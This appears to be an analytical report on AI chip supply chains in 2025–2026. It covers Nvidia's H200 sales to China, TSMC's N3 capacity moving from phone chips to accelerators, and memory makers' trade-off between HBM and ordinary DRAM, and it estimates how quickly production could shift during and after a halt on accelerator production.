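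Nvidia had around 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which cites Reuters. Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million at about $27,000 each, and Nvidia asked TSMC to expand production, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia asks TSMC to expand H200 production amid strong demand in China* (2025).

Filling those orders would have meant making about 1.3 million more H200s. By the same arithmetic as for the H20, this would have taken roughly 25,000 to 43,000 wafers, or about a month of the leading-edge wafers that went into AI chips in 2025. The memory would have been a bigger loss than the wafers, because two H200s, with 141 GB of HBM each, use about as much as one Nvidia B300, a much more powerful chip with 288 GB.

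#### The reported move to Rubin

In January 2026 the US government began to consider H200 export applications case by case. But in early March the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had stopped making H200s for China and moved the TSMC capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC immediately responded to questions about this, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halts China-bound H200 output, shifts TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin*.

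If the report is right, the transfer can't have been a simple change of masks, because the H200 uses TSMC's 4-nanometer process and Chiam and colleagues list Rubin on N3. TSMC can use some N5 tools for N3 production, but the freed N5 wafers more likely went to Blackwell or another chip on that node. Nvidia may have moved its orders and money to Rubin without TSMC converting a production line.

The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn added that Nvidia could reallocate or expand H200 capacity within about three months if policy changed, and could sell from stock in the meantime, according to TrendForce. This figure and the nine months for the H20 probably measure different things. Turning a blank wafer into a finished accelerator takes at least five months even with no waiting, so three months is more believable as the time to get capacity back. Adding five to seven months of production gives eight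 to ten months, close to Huang's estimate.

#### The restart

On March 17, less than two weeks after the reported halt, Huang said that Nvidia had purchase orders from China and was restarting H200 manufacturing. It still hadn't delivered any H200s to China, according to Semafor's *Nvidia restarts H200 chip manufacturing for China* (2026). In mid-July a US Commerce Department official said that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers.

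Those first chips almost certainly came from stock or from dies that Nvidia already had. Only about 17 weeks had passed since Huang's announcement, too little time for new wafers to go through the whole production chain.

Sales remained small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress, by then interim chief executive, didn't explain why. The Chinese government had been restricting imports to reduce dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval.

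At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s. Adding the 600,000 in Hong Kong gives nearly the number Nvidia had in stock at the end of 2025. This could be a coincidence, since Nvidia may have sold some of the old stock elsewhere and replaced it with new chips. But the restart may have added very few H200s, and most of the chips in Hong Kong may be more than a year old.

Politics delayed sales of both chips more than manufacturing did. The US government took months to issue licenses, and the Chinese government then held up the imports.

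### One product in a busy supply chain

The H20 was a small part of Nvidia's business even before the ban. It brought in 12% of data center revenue in the quarter when the ban began. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue. TSMC could replace the H20's orders without looking for civilian customers. A halt on all accelerators would leave TSMC with many times as many wafers to fill and no other AI chips to fill them with.

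During the ban, memory makers also kept producing HBM, TSMC kept packaging accelerators and server makers kept assembling AI systems for other customers, so their workers stayed in practice and their equipment in use. After a general halt, many CoWoS packaging lines would have stood idle and some HBM production would have moved to ordinary memory, so companies would have to restart several stages at once. That could easily take longer than nine months, especially after a pause of several years.

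A general restart could also be faster. The H20 and H200 were old products competing for memory and capacity with newer chips that Nvidia preferred to make. After a general halt, chip companies would restart their best designs first and would probably pay whatever it took to get wafers back from phone makers. They could also prepare if they knew the end date in advance, whereas Nvidia had to guess what two governments would do next.

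A general halt without a grace period would leave far more unfinished stock than the H20 ban did. An accelerator takes five to seven months to make from a blank wafer, so about that many months of the industry's output are in production at any time. Governments would have to decide whether companies could finish those chips and who would hold them until the halt ended.

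## The move of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity from phones to AI in 2026

During 2026, TSMC's N3 node went from mainly making phone and PC processors to mainly serving AI. This is the largest recent change in the use of leading-edge capacity. It affected a whole node, while Nvidia's reported move from H200s to Rubin involved one customer and two AI chips. A pause would require the opposite shift, from AI back to phones. That would probably take longer than the shift to AI did, because phone makers are moving their newest designs to N2 and expensive memory has weakened demand for phones.

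### Why accelerators converged on N3

In 2025 TSMC still mostly made phone and AI chips on different nodes. It counted Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 chips in the N5 family and used N3 to make chips for customers such as Apple and MediaTek, according to heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble*.

Chiam and colleagues write that the first version of N3 had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered. N3E was cheaper and attracted more customers. Accelerator designers had good reason to let phone makers use the process first, because accelerator dies are large and a large die is more likely to contain a defect that can ruin it.

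By 2026 nearly all the main AI accelerators had moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, N3. AMD's MI350X was already on it, and Google's TPU v7 had entered production in 2025. Amazon's Trainium3 entered production in early 2026, and Nvidia's Rubin ramped up during the year. AMD's next accelerator, the MI400, uses N2 for its main computing dies but N3 for the supporting dies.

Other data center chips also moved to N3, including Nvidia's Vera host CPU, its newest switch chips and the processors that drive optical cables. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei also listed HBM base dies, the logic layer at the bottom of a memory stack, among the products made on N3.

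### Why TSMC could not simply add capacity

TSMC had not planned for so much demand. The AI buildout began in late 2022, but the company's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC had historically stopped adding capacity to a node once the node reached its target, and that it reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node. Under that policy, TSMC would have stopped expanding N3 just as accelerators moved to it.

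TSMC could not have added enough capacity just by buying more machines, because it was short of finished clean-room space. Chipmaking machines have to stand in a clean room, a hall with filtered air and tightly controlled temperature and vibration. Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. TSMC is closing two old fabs that use smaller wafers so it can use their space to support leading-edge production.

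The first additional N3 fab, in Tainan, Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027. An Arizona fab and the second new Tainan fab will follow, and a Japanese fab is due in 2028. On TSMC's July call, an analyst said he and his colleagues assumed demand for N3 and newer nodes exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap very big. In October he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

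If governments redirected existing lines during a pause but let all the planned fabs open, TSMC would have to find still more civilian orders every year. If they also stopped construction, those fabs would take three to five years to build and ramp up after the pause, far longer than switching a working line back to accelerators.

### How TSMC divided the wafers

Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and write that it gave AI customers clear priority in 2026. AI chips each bring in more money because they are larger and need more complex packaging. AI has also driven most of TSMC's growth. The big AI labs have committed to buying computing power for years ahead, while the phone market is saturated by comparison.

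Wei denied in April that TSMC picks and chooses among its customers. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if phone makers kept much of their existing capacity while AI took most of the growth. TSMC's revenue fits that explanation fairly well.

The table combines figures from TSMC's quarterly report for the end of 2025, its 2026 calls and the third-quarter transcript published by 张. Revenue for 2025 is calculated backward from later growth rates. High-performance computing (HPC) is TSMC's category for AI accelerators, PC and server processors and networking chips.

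| Quarter | TSMC revenue | HPC share | Phone share | Approximate phone revenue | N5 share of wafer revenue | N3 share | N2 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $33.1 billion | 57% | 30% | $9.9 billion | 37% | 23% | 0% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $33.7 billion | 55% | 32% | $10.8 billion | 35% | 28% | 0% |
| First, 2026 | $35.9 billion | 61% | 26% | $9.3 billion | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Second, 2026 | $40.2 billion | 66% | 22% | $8.8 billion | 33% | 30% | 3% |
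| Third, 2026 | $46.7 billion | 68% | 21% | $9.8 billion | 28% | 33% | 8% |

Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell from 30% to 21% in a year, but phone revenue in dollars barely changed. High-performance computing revenue rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion, which accounts for nearly all of TSMC's growth. Revenue from 3-nanometer chips roughly doubled over the same period.

Phone revenue can hold steady while phone makers get fewer N3 wafers, because they may also be buying N2 wafers, which cost more. Wei says both phone and AI customers want N2. If phone makers bought half of TSMC's N2 output in the third quarter of 2026, their spending on all older nodes fell by nearly a fifth from a year earlier. The one-half share is an assumption, because TSMC doesn't break down N2 revenue by type of customer.

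TSMC rations scarce wafers instead of selling them to the highest bidder. Wei said in July that the company would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, because its customers couldn't survive that. He also doubts their combined forecasts, joking that every customer tells him the truth but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks the construction of AI data centers to make sure its chips won't sit in storage, and it agrees with customers on a balance between CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators.

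TSMC's influence over its customers seems to be growing. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply chain sources thought the company was increasingly open about its bargaining power on its October call. After a pause, TSMC could use that power to move wafers back to AI quickly, unless governments or long-term contracts with phone makers prevented it.

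### How many accelerators a phone wafer makes

Chiam and colleagues estimated how many more accelerators TSMC could make by reallocating 3-nanometer (N3) wafers from phone chips. They expected phone makers to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, or about 36,000 a month.

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers moved | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | About 0.1 million | About 0.3 million |
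| 25% | 109,250 | About 0.7 million | About 1.5 million |

The 25% case works out to about six Rubin GPUs or 14 TPUs per wafer. The 5% case appears to yield fewer Rubins per wafer only because of rounding. At the rate in the 25% case, the 21,850 wafers in the 5% case would make about 140,000 Rubins.

Six Rubins per wafer is surprisingly few. A Rubin has two main dies, each nearly as large as a lithography machine can print. About 60 dies that large fit on a wafer, and if 50% to 85% of them worked, one wafer would supply 15 to 25 Rubins.

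Part of the difference may come from other N3 chips in a Rubin rack, such as the Vera CPUs and switch chips, if the estimate includes them. Chiam and colleagues may also have counted only the GPUs that could be finished in 2026, or assumed low yields on a new product. The actual number of accelerators per wafer could be two to four times higher than their estimate, at least when counting only the GPU dies.

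Inspectors would need a better figure than this, because even at the lower rate, a fab that secretly used one in 20 of its phone wafers for Rubin accelerators could make more than 100,000 of them a year.

An N3 wafer yields about 500 phone processors of 100 square millimeters each. One Rubin therefore uses as much wafer as about 80 phone processors at Chiam and colleagues' rate, or 20 to 33 at the higher rate. If a halt freed the wafers for a million Rubins, phone makers would have to take about 78 million processors to use them all, at Chiam and colleagues' rate.

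AI also used more N3 wafers than phones did, about 650,000 over the year, or 54,000 a month. Phones, PCs and other non-AI chips shared the remaining 40% or so of N3 capacity. Even if phones had used all of that 40%, phone makers alone would have had to order two and a half times as many wafers as they did to absorb AI's share if AI production had halted.

#### Memory and packaging limits

Wafers moved from phones to AI yield dies, which still need memory and packaging to become accelerators. A Rubin carries 288 GB of HBM, so 0.7 million of them would need about 200 million GB. Other figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that this is about 5% of HBM demand in 2026, when memory makers had little to spare. Memory from canceled phones can't directly replace HBM because it is a different product.

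In March, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was becoming less of a problem. TSMC was planning its CoWoS capacity to match the limited supply of N3 wafers, and it could pass work to outside packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor. Amkor had packaged H200s for China, for example. Intel offered an alternative to CoWoS that Google and Amazon were starting to use.

Supply looked tighter by July, when Wei said on TSMC's call that a shortage of packaging capacity was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's competing packaging technology because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. Chip-testing machines were also scarce. In October TSMC said it had signed a deal with GlobalFoundries, another foundry, as part of its plans for packaging and testing, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*.

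Extra phone wafers might therefore have added few accelerators in mid-2026, whatever the arithmetic suggests.

### Converting N5 tools to N3

While TSMC waits for new fabs, it is converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers in Tainan. Each converted tool adds N3 capacity but reduces N5 capacity. Wei mentioned the conversion in April, July and October, so it is ongoing.

TSMC didn't say on its April or July calls how long a conversion takes, and its revenue gives only a hint. N3 revenue rose by about 70% between the first and third quarters of 2026, although none of the additional N3 fabs had opened. N5 revenue stayed almost flat at about $13 billion a quarter, despite strong demand for Blackwell.

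That pattern is consistent with TSMC moving tools from N5 to N3 within months. But TSMC could also have raised prices, installed more tools in existing fabs or run those fabs more efficiently, and Wei said productivity was improving at all its sites. The revenue figures can't separate these effects.

TSMC also did not say whether converted tools can go back to N5. Since neighboring nodes share 85% to 90% of their tools, most of the machines could probably return after engineers changed their settings and ran test wafers. The rest would be harder to bring back if TSMC has removed N5-only machines to make room for N3 equipment, because it would have to find space for them again. TSMC has had no commercial reason to convert tools back, because N3 has been the scarcer node.

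A pause wouldn't usually require TSMC to convert its N3 lines back to N5. The converted lines could make N3 phone processors during the pause and N3 accelerators again afterward. The conversion to N3 would matter more if the extra civilian demand were for N5 products, such as chips for cheaper phones or cars. It also increases the overhang, because more capacity would be ready for the newer accelerators.

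#### Support between nodes

TSMC also lets its N7, N5 and N3 lines support one another. One way to do this is to send wafers to another fab for some of their layers, which frees time on the busiest N3 machines, as Chiam and colleagues describe. Some layers of a wafer sold as N3 may therefore have been made on an older node's machines.

Sending N3 wafers to the N7 and N5 lines is easier to reverse than converting a line because the machines stay where they are. TSMC can stop as soon as the N3 lines have room. In a halt, though, the N7 and N5 lines would lose that work, so counting only canceled N3 wafers would understate the idle capacity.

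### Lost wafers and lost demand

Phone makers may have bought fewer N3 wafers because TSMC gave the capacity to AI chips, or because they could sell fewer phones. Phone makers that couldn't get enough wafers would order more as soon as a pause began, but those that had lost customers would not.

Memory became more expensive in 2026 as AI used more of it, and that raised the price of phones. By March, phone chip companies had placed orders on the assumption that phone sales would grow slightly that year. Chiam and colleagues wrote that month that they already saw signs the forecast would change to a fall of more than 10%, and they expected TSMC to give the unneeded wafers to AI.

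If phone makers' N3 orders fell by 10% to 15%, in line with the analysts' main forecast for consumer devices, they would have given up 44,000 to 66,000 wafers over the year. AI customers could have used these to make about 300,000 to 400,000 Rubins without displacing orders that other customers still wanted.

The real number is probably lower because N3 is used in expensive phones. In January 2026 TSMC's managers said that buyers of high-end phones and PCs were less sensitive to memory prices, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In April Wei saw a somewhat softer market for phones and PCs overall but said high-end phones were still doing better.

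TSMC's phone revenue did not collapse either. It fell 11% in the first quarter of 2026, a smaller drop than the 16% that TSMC had called seasonal two years earlier. It fell another 4% in the second quarter, then rose 10% in the third. Revenue reflects only the wafers that customers received, so it doesn't measure how many more they would have bought.

Some demand probably also went unmet. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to be unable to fill all the orders for phone and PC chips that stayed on N3 in 2027. No company publishes the orders it refuses, so it is impossible to say how much of the capacity freed by a halt those customers would take.

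Some server CPU makers might also be waiting for wafers. Wei said in July that AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, were increasing demand for CPUs in data centers. TSMC can't tell which of the server CPUs it makes are for AI rather than ordinary work. Existing AI systems could keep running during a halt, so some of this demand would probably remain, but without new accelerators it would grow more slowly.

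During a long pause, phone sales might return to normal if memory makers switched from HBM to ordinary memory, making phones cheaper. This recovery would only restore the orders phone makers had before memory prices rose, and it would take longer than changing the masks on an N3 line.

### Whether phone makers would return to N3

According to Chiam and colleagues, customers who couldn't get enough N3 wafers could either keep selling an existing product for longer or move directly to N2.

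The first option is easy to reverse. If a phone maker still uses an N3 processor, TSMC can make more as soon as it has spare capacity. Once newer phones come out, the same processor could go into cheaper models.

Moving to N2 is much harder to undo. In an N3 transistor, the gate that controls the current wraps around an upright fin of silicon. N2, which TSMC's annual report describes as its first generation of nanosheet transistors, uses thin horizontal layers that the gate surrounds completely. An N2 processor would therefore have to be physically redesigned before an N3 line could make it, and the work would take a year or more. Phone makers would probably not want to pay for a redesign that made their chips slower and used more power.

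Phone makers' move to N2 was already under way in 2026. N2 shipments grew so quickly in the third quarter that they lowered TSMC's gross margin, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). 张 reports that TSMC expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. Some of the move would have happened anyway, because phone makers normally adopt each new node early. Chiam and colleagues report that the N3 shortage sped it up, but they don't estimate by how much.

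AI chips are also moving to N2, starting with the MI400. In a halt, phone makers could use the N2 wafers meant for these chips to make more of their current processors. Those wafers would be easier to redirect than N3 wafers, but more N2 capacity for phones would give phone makers less reason to go back to N3.

TSMC could try to attract these customers with lower prices. N3 production began in late 2022, and an analyst on the April call noted that some of the equipment would be fully depreciated by 2027. TSMC's accounting costs would then fall, so it could make a profit at a lower price. Makers of cheaper phones would be the most likely to accept, since they care more about cost.

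#### A16 and data-center chips

TSMC's next addition to the N2 family, A16, is less suitable for phones. It puts the wires that supply power on the back of the wafer, which leaves more space on the front for signal wires. TSMC designed it mainly for data-center chips, which draw a lot of power and have complicated wiring. Phone processors use far less power, so the benefit is smaller and may not justify the extra manufacturing steps.

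A halt could therefore leave makers of server CPUs as the only intended customers for A16 lines. TSMC might be able to use much of the equipment for ordinary N2 wafers, because both processes use nanosheet transistors. The machines that thin the wafer and build the wiring on its back would be mostly idle.

TSMC plans to repeat this division in its following generation. A14, due to enter volume production in 2028, has attracted both phone and data-center customers. A12, due a year later, adds power wiring on the back of the wafer.

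## Memory makers' choice between AI memory and ordinary DRAM

A phone maker can't use extra processors unless it can also get memory. In March 2026 Micron said a shortage of DRAM and flash storage was limiting sales of both AI and ordinary servers.

AI used about 650,000 N3 wafers that year, enough for roughly 325 million phone processors. At 12 GB per phone, the amount in most flagship models, those phones would have needed about 31 billion gigabits of DRAM. (A gigabyte is eight gigabits.) That is about 8% of the DRAM that customers wanted in 2026, and memory makers had none to spare.

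Halting accelerator production would also end most demand for HBM, which memory makers produce on the same lines as ordinary DRAM. They could relieve the shortage by switching those lines to ordinary DRAM, but the switch would take months.

### How HBM production differs

HBM and DDR5 (the ordinary memory in new PCs and servers) both begin as DRAM wafers and go through much the same early steps. But they are different chips made with different masks, so a half-finished HBM wafer can't become DDR5.

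Through-silicon vias, the vertical metal connections that carry power and data between the layers of a stack, take up a lot of space on an HBM die. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) compares two SK Hynix chips and finds that the ordinary DRAM chip stores 85% more data per square millimeter than the HBM chip.

To make the vias, the factory etches holes in the wafer and fills them with metal. It then glues the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinds down the back until the vias show. Most HBM wafers also need tiny metal bumps on both sides to connect the layers.

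Specialized machines then stack 8 or 12 memory dies on a base die, which handles communication with the accelerator. Each layer adds a chance of a defect. If 99% of the bonds succeed, about 92% of 8-layer stacks and 89% of 12-layer stacks will work.

A memory maker that switched from HBM to ordinary DRAM would still use its lithography machines and most other wafer tools, but much of its equipment for vias, grinding and stacking would sit idle. Converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM is harder because the line needs all of that equipment first. Patel and colleagues call the via tools the main bottleneck in this conversion.

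#### Base dies

A halt would free some capacity at Samsung's foundry, which makes base dies for HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, on a 4-nanometer process. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Allocates 50%+ of Pyeongtaek Foundry Capacity to HBM4 Base Die* (2026) puts the foundry's total capacity at 30,000 wafers a month. According to Wang's *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (2026), the base dies were taking 50% to 60% of Samsung's 4-nanometer capacity by August.

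If both figures refer to the same lines, base dies use 15,000 to 18,000 wafers a month, about half as many as halting accelerator production would have freed in 2025. Samsung would probably struggle to refill those lines, because it didn't have enough outside customers to fill them before HBM4.

#### The three-to-one ratio

Micron says in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that HBM takes three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same amount of memory. The company expects the ratio to rise with each generation. Chiam and colleagues think it could reach nearly four with HBM4.

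Older estimates are lower. In 2024 TrendForce estimated that an HBM die was 35% to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity and that yields were 20% to 30% lower, according to TechPowerUp. Together these figures imply that HBM uses about 1.7 to 2.1 times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5. Newer HBM has taller stacks and is harder to make, which may explain some of the difference. In April 2026 Samsung's yield on DRAM dies for HBM4 was reportedly below 60%, while a mature process reaches about 80%.

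### The shift to HBM and the price reversal of 2026

HBM accounted for 8.4% of DRAM industry revenue in 2023. TweakTown reports that TrendForce expected that share to reach about 20% in 2024, with HBM taking 14% of DRAM capacity by the end of the year. In September 2026, Samsung executive Kim Taewoo put HBM's share of DRAM wafer capacity at about 20% and expected it to reach nearly 30% in 2027 (卜, 2026, *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*).

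TrendForce reports that Samsung and SK Hynix could each make 160,000 to 170,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. Their combined capacity was about ten times the number of leading-edge logic wafers that accelerators used that year.

Memory makers expanded HBM production because HBM was more profitable than ordinary DRAM, but this left fewer wafers for ordinary DRAM and helped push up its price. In January 2026, analysts expected Samsung's average price to rise 116% that year for ordinary DRAM and 8% for HBM, and SK Hynix's to rise 78% and 1%, according to S&P Global (2026).

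HBM prices couldn't rise as fast as ordinary DRAM prices because memory makers negotiate them once a year, compared with every quarter for ordinary DRAM. By December 2025 Micron had agreed on prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said in March that the company's other products had higher margins than HBM. Samsung confirmed on April 30 that ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM, Digital Today reports.

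#### How the three companies responded

Samsung considered moving some production of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, to ordinary DRAM, which could have added as many as 80,000 wafers a month. It also reportedly planned to prioritize server DRAM over HBM4, but had changed its mind by March 2026 because Nvidia, AMD and other customers wanted more HBM4. In April the company said it would keep a balanced mix. It worried that a shortage of HBM would hold back construction of AI data centers, which also use ordinary memory.

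SK Hynix moved somewhat further toward ordinary DRAM. In April it was reportedly about to cut its planned HBM4 shipments for the year by 20% to 30% because Nvidia's Rubin was delayed, according to TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026). It planned to make more HBM3E and server DRAM instead. By June it was also postponing the conversion of some HBM3E lines to HBM4 and focusing more on ordinary DRAM.

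These changes had little effect on the total supply of HBM4. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026) lowered its forecast for SK Hynix's shipments that year from 4.5 billion to 4 billion gigabits, but raised Samsung's from 3.5 billion to 4 billion. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Rubin in March and was increasing production about twice as fast as it had for 12-layer HBM3E, according to S&P Global (2026).

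In July Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly giving any flexible capacity to server DDR5 and other ordinary memory, while still making all the HBM they had promised to customers (Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). The advantage of ordinary DRAM was already shrinking. *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권 (2026)) reports that ordinary DRAM prices were rising more slowly and that all three memory makers were trying to improve their HBM4 yields to earn more from HBM. TrendForce now expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027.

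Memory makers therefore changed their plans within months when prices changed, but they mostly moved capacity they hadn't yet promised to anyone. None of these reports describes a company converting a large HBM line to ordinary DRAM, or gives the time it would take. A halt would give memory makers a stronger reason to switch than price changes did, because it would remove the customers for HBM altogether.

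### The effect on phones and PCs

The price increase was large enough to matter to phone buyers. S&P Global puts Samsung's average price for ordinary DRAM at $0.36 in 2025 and $0.79 in 2026, presumably per gigabit. At those prices, the memory in a 12 GB phone would rise from about $35 to $76.

That $41 increase roughly equals the cost of the N3 silicon in a phone processor, $40 in the earlier example. Even if TSMC gave its wafers away, a phone maker would save only about enough to cover the higher price of memory. Cheaper memory could therefore do more for phone sales than any realistic discount on processors.

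Micron warned in December 2025 that memory shortages might limit PC shipments in 2026. Its phone and PC division had just increased revenue by 13% in a quarter while selling less memory. Chiam and colleagues thought memory makers had already planned for the forecast 10% to 15% fall in consumer device shipments.

These are forecasts, so they don't show how much the shortage actually reduced sales. But prices kept rising, and in August TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise another 13% to 18% in one quarter.

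### How much ordinary DRAM a halt could add

Chiam and colleagues estimated that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free 27.69 billion gigabits of DRAM in 2026. This was about 7% of total DRAM demand and nearly 80% of HBM demand, which is enough information to estimate the effect of converting all HBM production:

- HBM demand: 27.69 billion ÷ 0.8 = about 35 billion gigabits
- Total DRAM demand: 27.69 billion ÷ 0.07 = about 396 billion gigabits
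- HBM's share of demand: 35 ÷ 396 = about 9%
- Ordinary DRAM from the same wafers: 35 billion × 3 = about 105 billion gigabits
- Share of total DRAM demand: 105 ÷ 396 = about 27%

The supply of ordinary DRAM would rise by about 29%, from 361 billion to 466 billion gigabits. This result depends heavily on the ratio between HBM and ordinary DRAM.

| Ordinary bits per HBM bit | Ordinary DRAM gained (billion gigabits) | Share of total DRAM demand | HBM's implied share of DRAM wafers |
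|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 18% | 16% |
| 3 | 105 | 27% | 23% |
| 4 | 140 | 35% | 28% |

As a check, the last column uses Kim's figure of about 20% of DRAM wafers, which implies a ratio of roughly 2.6 and a gain of about 23% of total demand. A ratio of three is therefore plausible but may be slightly high for 2026.

By the same estimates, all consumer devices would use about 111 billion gigabits a year. Converting HBM production could nearly double their supply, but phone and PC makers would need far less than that. Making up for a 10% to 15% fall in shipments would take 11 to 17 billion gigabits, or about a tenth to a sixth of the gain. Memory for the 325 million extra phones would take another 30% of it.

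A halt would also free the ordinary DRAM that now goes into AI servers. The 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack have about 21 terabytes of HBM in total, and Micron says its low-power DRAM modules allow more than 50 terabytes of ordinary memory per rack. Phones also use low-power DRAM, so memory makers could redirect these wafers to phones without converting any HBM lines, although the chips would need different packaging.

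#### Why the gain could be smaller or later

The first delay is production time. TrendForce estimated in 2024 that HBM takes more than two quarters from the start of a wafer to final packaging, and that DDR5 takes one and a half to two months less. New DDR5 wafers would therefore take at least about four months to become finished memory.

Memory makers would also need enough capacity to test and package 29% more ordinary DRAM, and the machines that stack HBM wouldn't help much with that. The extra wafers would have to carry the types of chips customers need, since phones, PCs and servers use different memory chips.

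The first extra DRAM chips might go to data center owners rather than phone makers if memory makers owed data center owners more DRAM than they could deliver. Micron expected data centers to use more than half of the industry's memory in 2026, and owners of ordinary servers were also short of DRAM. SK Hynix has a three-year agreement to supply Microsoft with DDR5.

Memory makers would have little reason to convert every HBM line to ordinary DRAM, because once the shortage ended, extra output would lower the price of all the DRAM they sold. They might prefer to leave some of the former HBM capacity idle, and a government that wanted cheaper phones might have to pay them to use it.

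### The order of switching

If foundries and memory makers switched on the same day, extra phone processors and DRAM could arrive at about the same time, four months or more later. But phone makers order processors based on how many phones they expect to sell. They might wait for lower memory prices, which they negotiate every quarter, before ordering more processors. Memory makers could shorten that wait by promising larger deliveries as soon as governments announced a halt.

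With enough warning, memory makers could switch from HBM to ordinary DRAM while foundries were still starting accelerator wafers. HBM takes at least 26 weeks to make, while an accelerator's logic wafer takes about 14 to 21 weeks, including testing and cutting. Because HBM has to be ready before CoWoS packaging begins, the last HBM wafers would have to start about 5 to 12 weeks before the last logic wafers.

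After a pause, HBM production would again have to come first, because if foundries and memory makers restarted together, finished logic dies would wait 5 to 12 weeks for memory. Governments that wanted a slow restart could keep HBM production closed until they were ready for new accelerators.

A stockpile of HBM would remove the delay. When a halt began, about half a year's supply of HBM would be in production. In 2026 that was roughly 17.5 billion gigabits, enough for 7.6 million Rubin accelerators. If governments allowed memory makers to finish and store those stacks, chip companies could package new accelerators as soon as they had logic dies.

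The condition of the idle equipment also matters. In April 2025 Hanmi, which supplied most of SK Hynix's stacking machines, withdrew its service engineers in a dispute over orders. Patel and colleagues thought that without the engineers, SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, or even weeks. If memory makers left their machines idle for several years, suppliers might move such engineers to other work or stop making spare parts.

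Memory makers would need much longer if they had removed the equipment. Samsung planned to break ground on an HBM expansion in Onyang, South Korea, in October 2026 and start production there in 2029, according to *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October* (Wang, 2026). Converting lines in existing buildings is faster. At the end of 2025, Samsung reportedly aimed to add about 80,000 HBM wafers a month within a year, partly through conversion. More recent industry estimates put its average at about 180,000 a month in 2026 and 250,000 in 2027, so most of the increase may come later than planned.

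Contracts with civilian customers could also slow the return to HBM. EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026) reports that five-year agreements cover 70% of the ordinary DRAM and flash memory that Samsung plans to make. If Samsung signed similar contracts for its converted lines during a pause, it would have to break them, buy its way out or wait before returning to its earlier HBM output. Phone and PC makers would have good reason to hold Samsung to those contracts, because each gigabit of HBM it made would again displace about three gigabits of ordinary memory.

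## A worked example of halting accelerator production in 2027

Suppose governments stop AI accelerator production at the start of 2027 and let foundries use the capacity for civilian chips. On TSMC's N3 node alone, this would free about 1.9 million wafers a year. Buyers of existing phone, PC and server chips would probably take less than a third of them in the first year. After the pause, most of the N3 capacity would be ready for AI again within weeks, but memory and packaging would take longer to recover.

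### How many wafers a halt would free

Mujtaba (2026), in *TSMC 3nm & 2nm Wafer Output To Be Boosted By 20%*, relays a Taiwanese report that N3 capacity would reach 180,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. 정 (2026), in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*, gives the same figure and expects 210,000 by the middle of 2027. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take 86% of N3 output that year. If capacity stayed at 180,000, the calculation would be:

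180,000 wafers × 12 months × 86% = about 1.86 million wafers a year

That is about 155,000 wafers a month. The annual total is more than four times the 437,000 N3 wafers that Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use in 2026.

TSMC's revenue suggests that the capacity figure is about right. N3 brought in roughly $13 billion in the third quarter of 2026, excluding packaging and other services. TechNode reported that TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. At $23,000 a wafer, the quarter's N3 revenue works out to about 190,000 wafers a month.

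The 86% share is less certain. The total also leaves out accelerators made on N5 and N2, so a real halt would free more wafers.

#### If host CPUs and networking chips stay legal

Chiam and colleagues give no separate figure for accelerators, so the 86% includes host CPUs and networking chips.

A Rubin rack gives a rough idea of how much of AI's N3 silicon goes to chips other than accelerators. It has 72 GPUs with two large dies each, or 144 dies in all, and about 36 Vera CPUs, which are also made on N3. If each CPU used as much silicon as one GPU die, the CPUs would take a fifth of the total. Switch chips and optical processors add to that, so a quarter is a reasonable assumption for the share across all of AI's N3 wafers.

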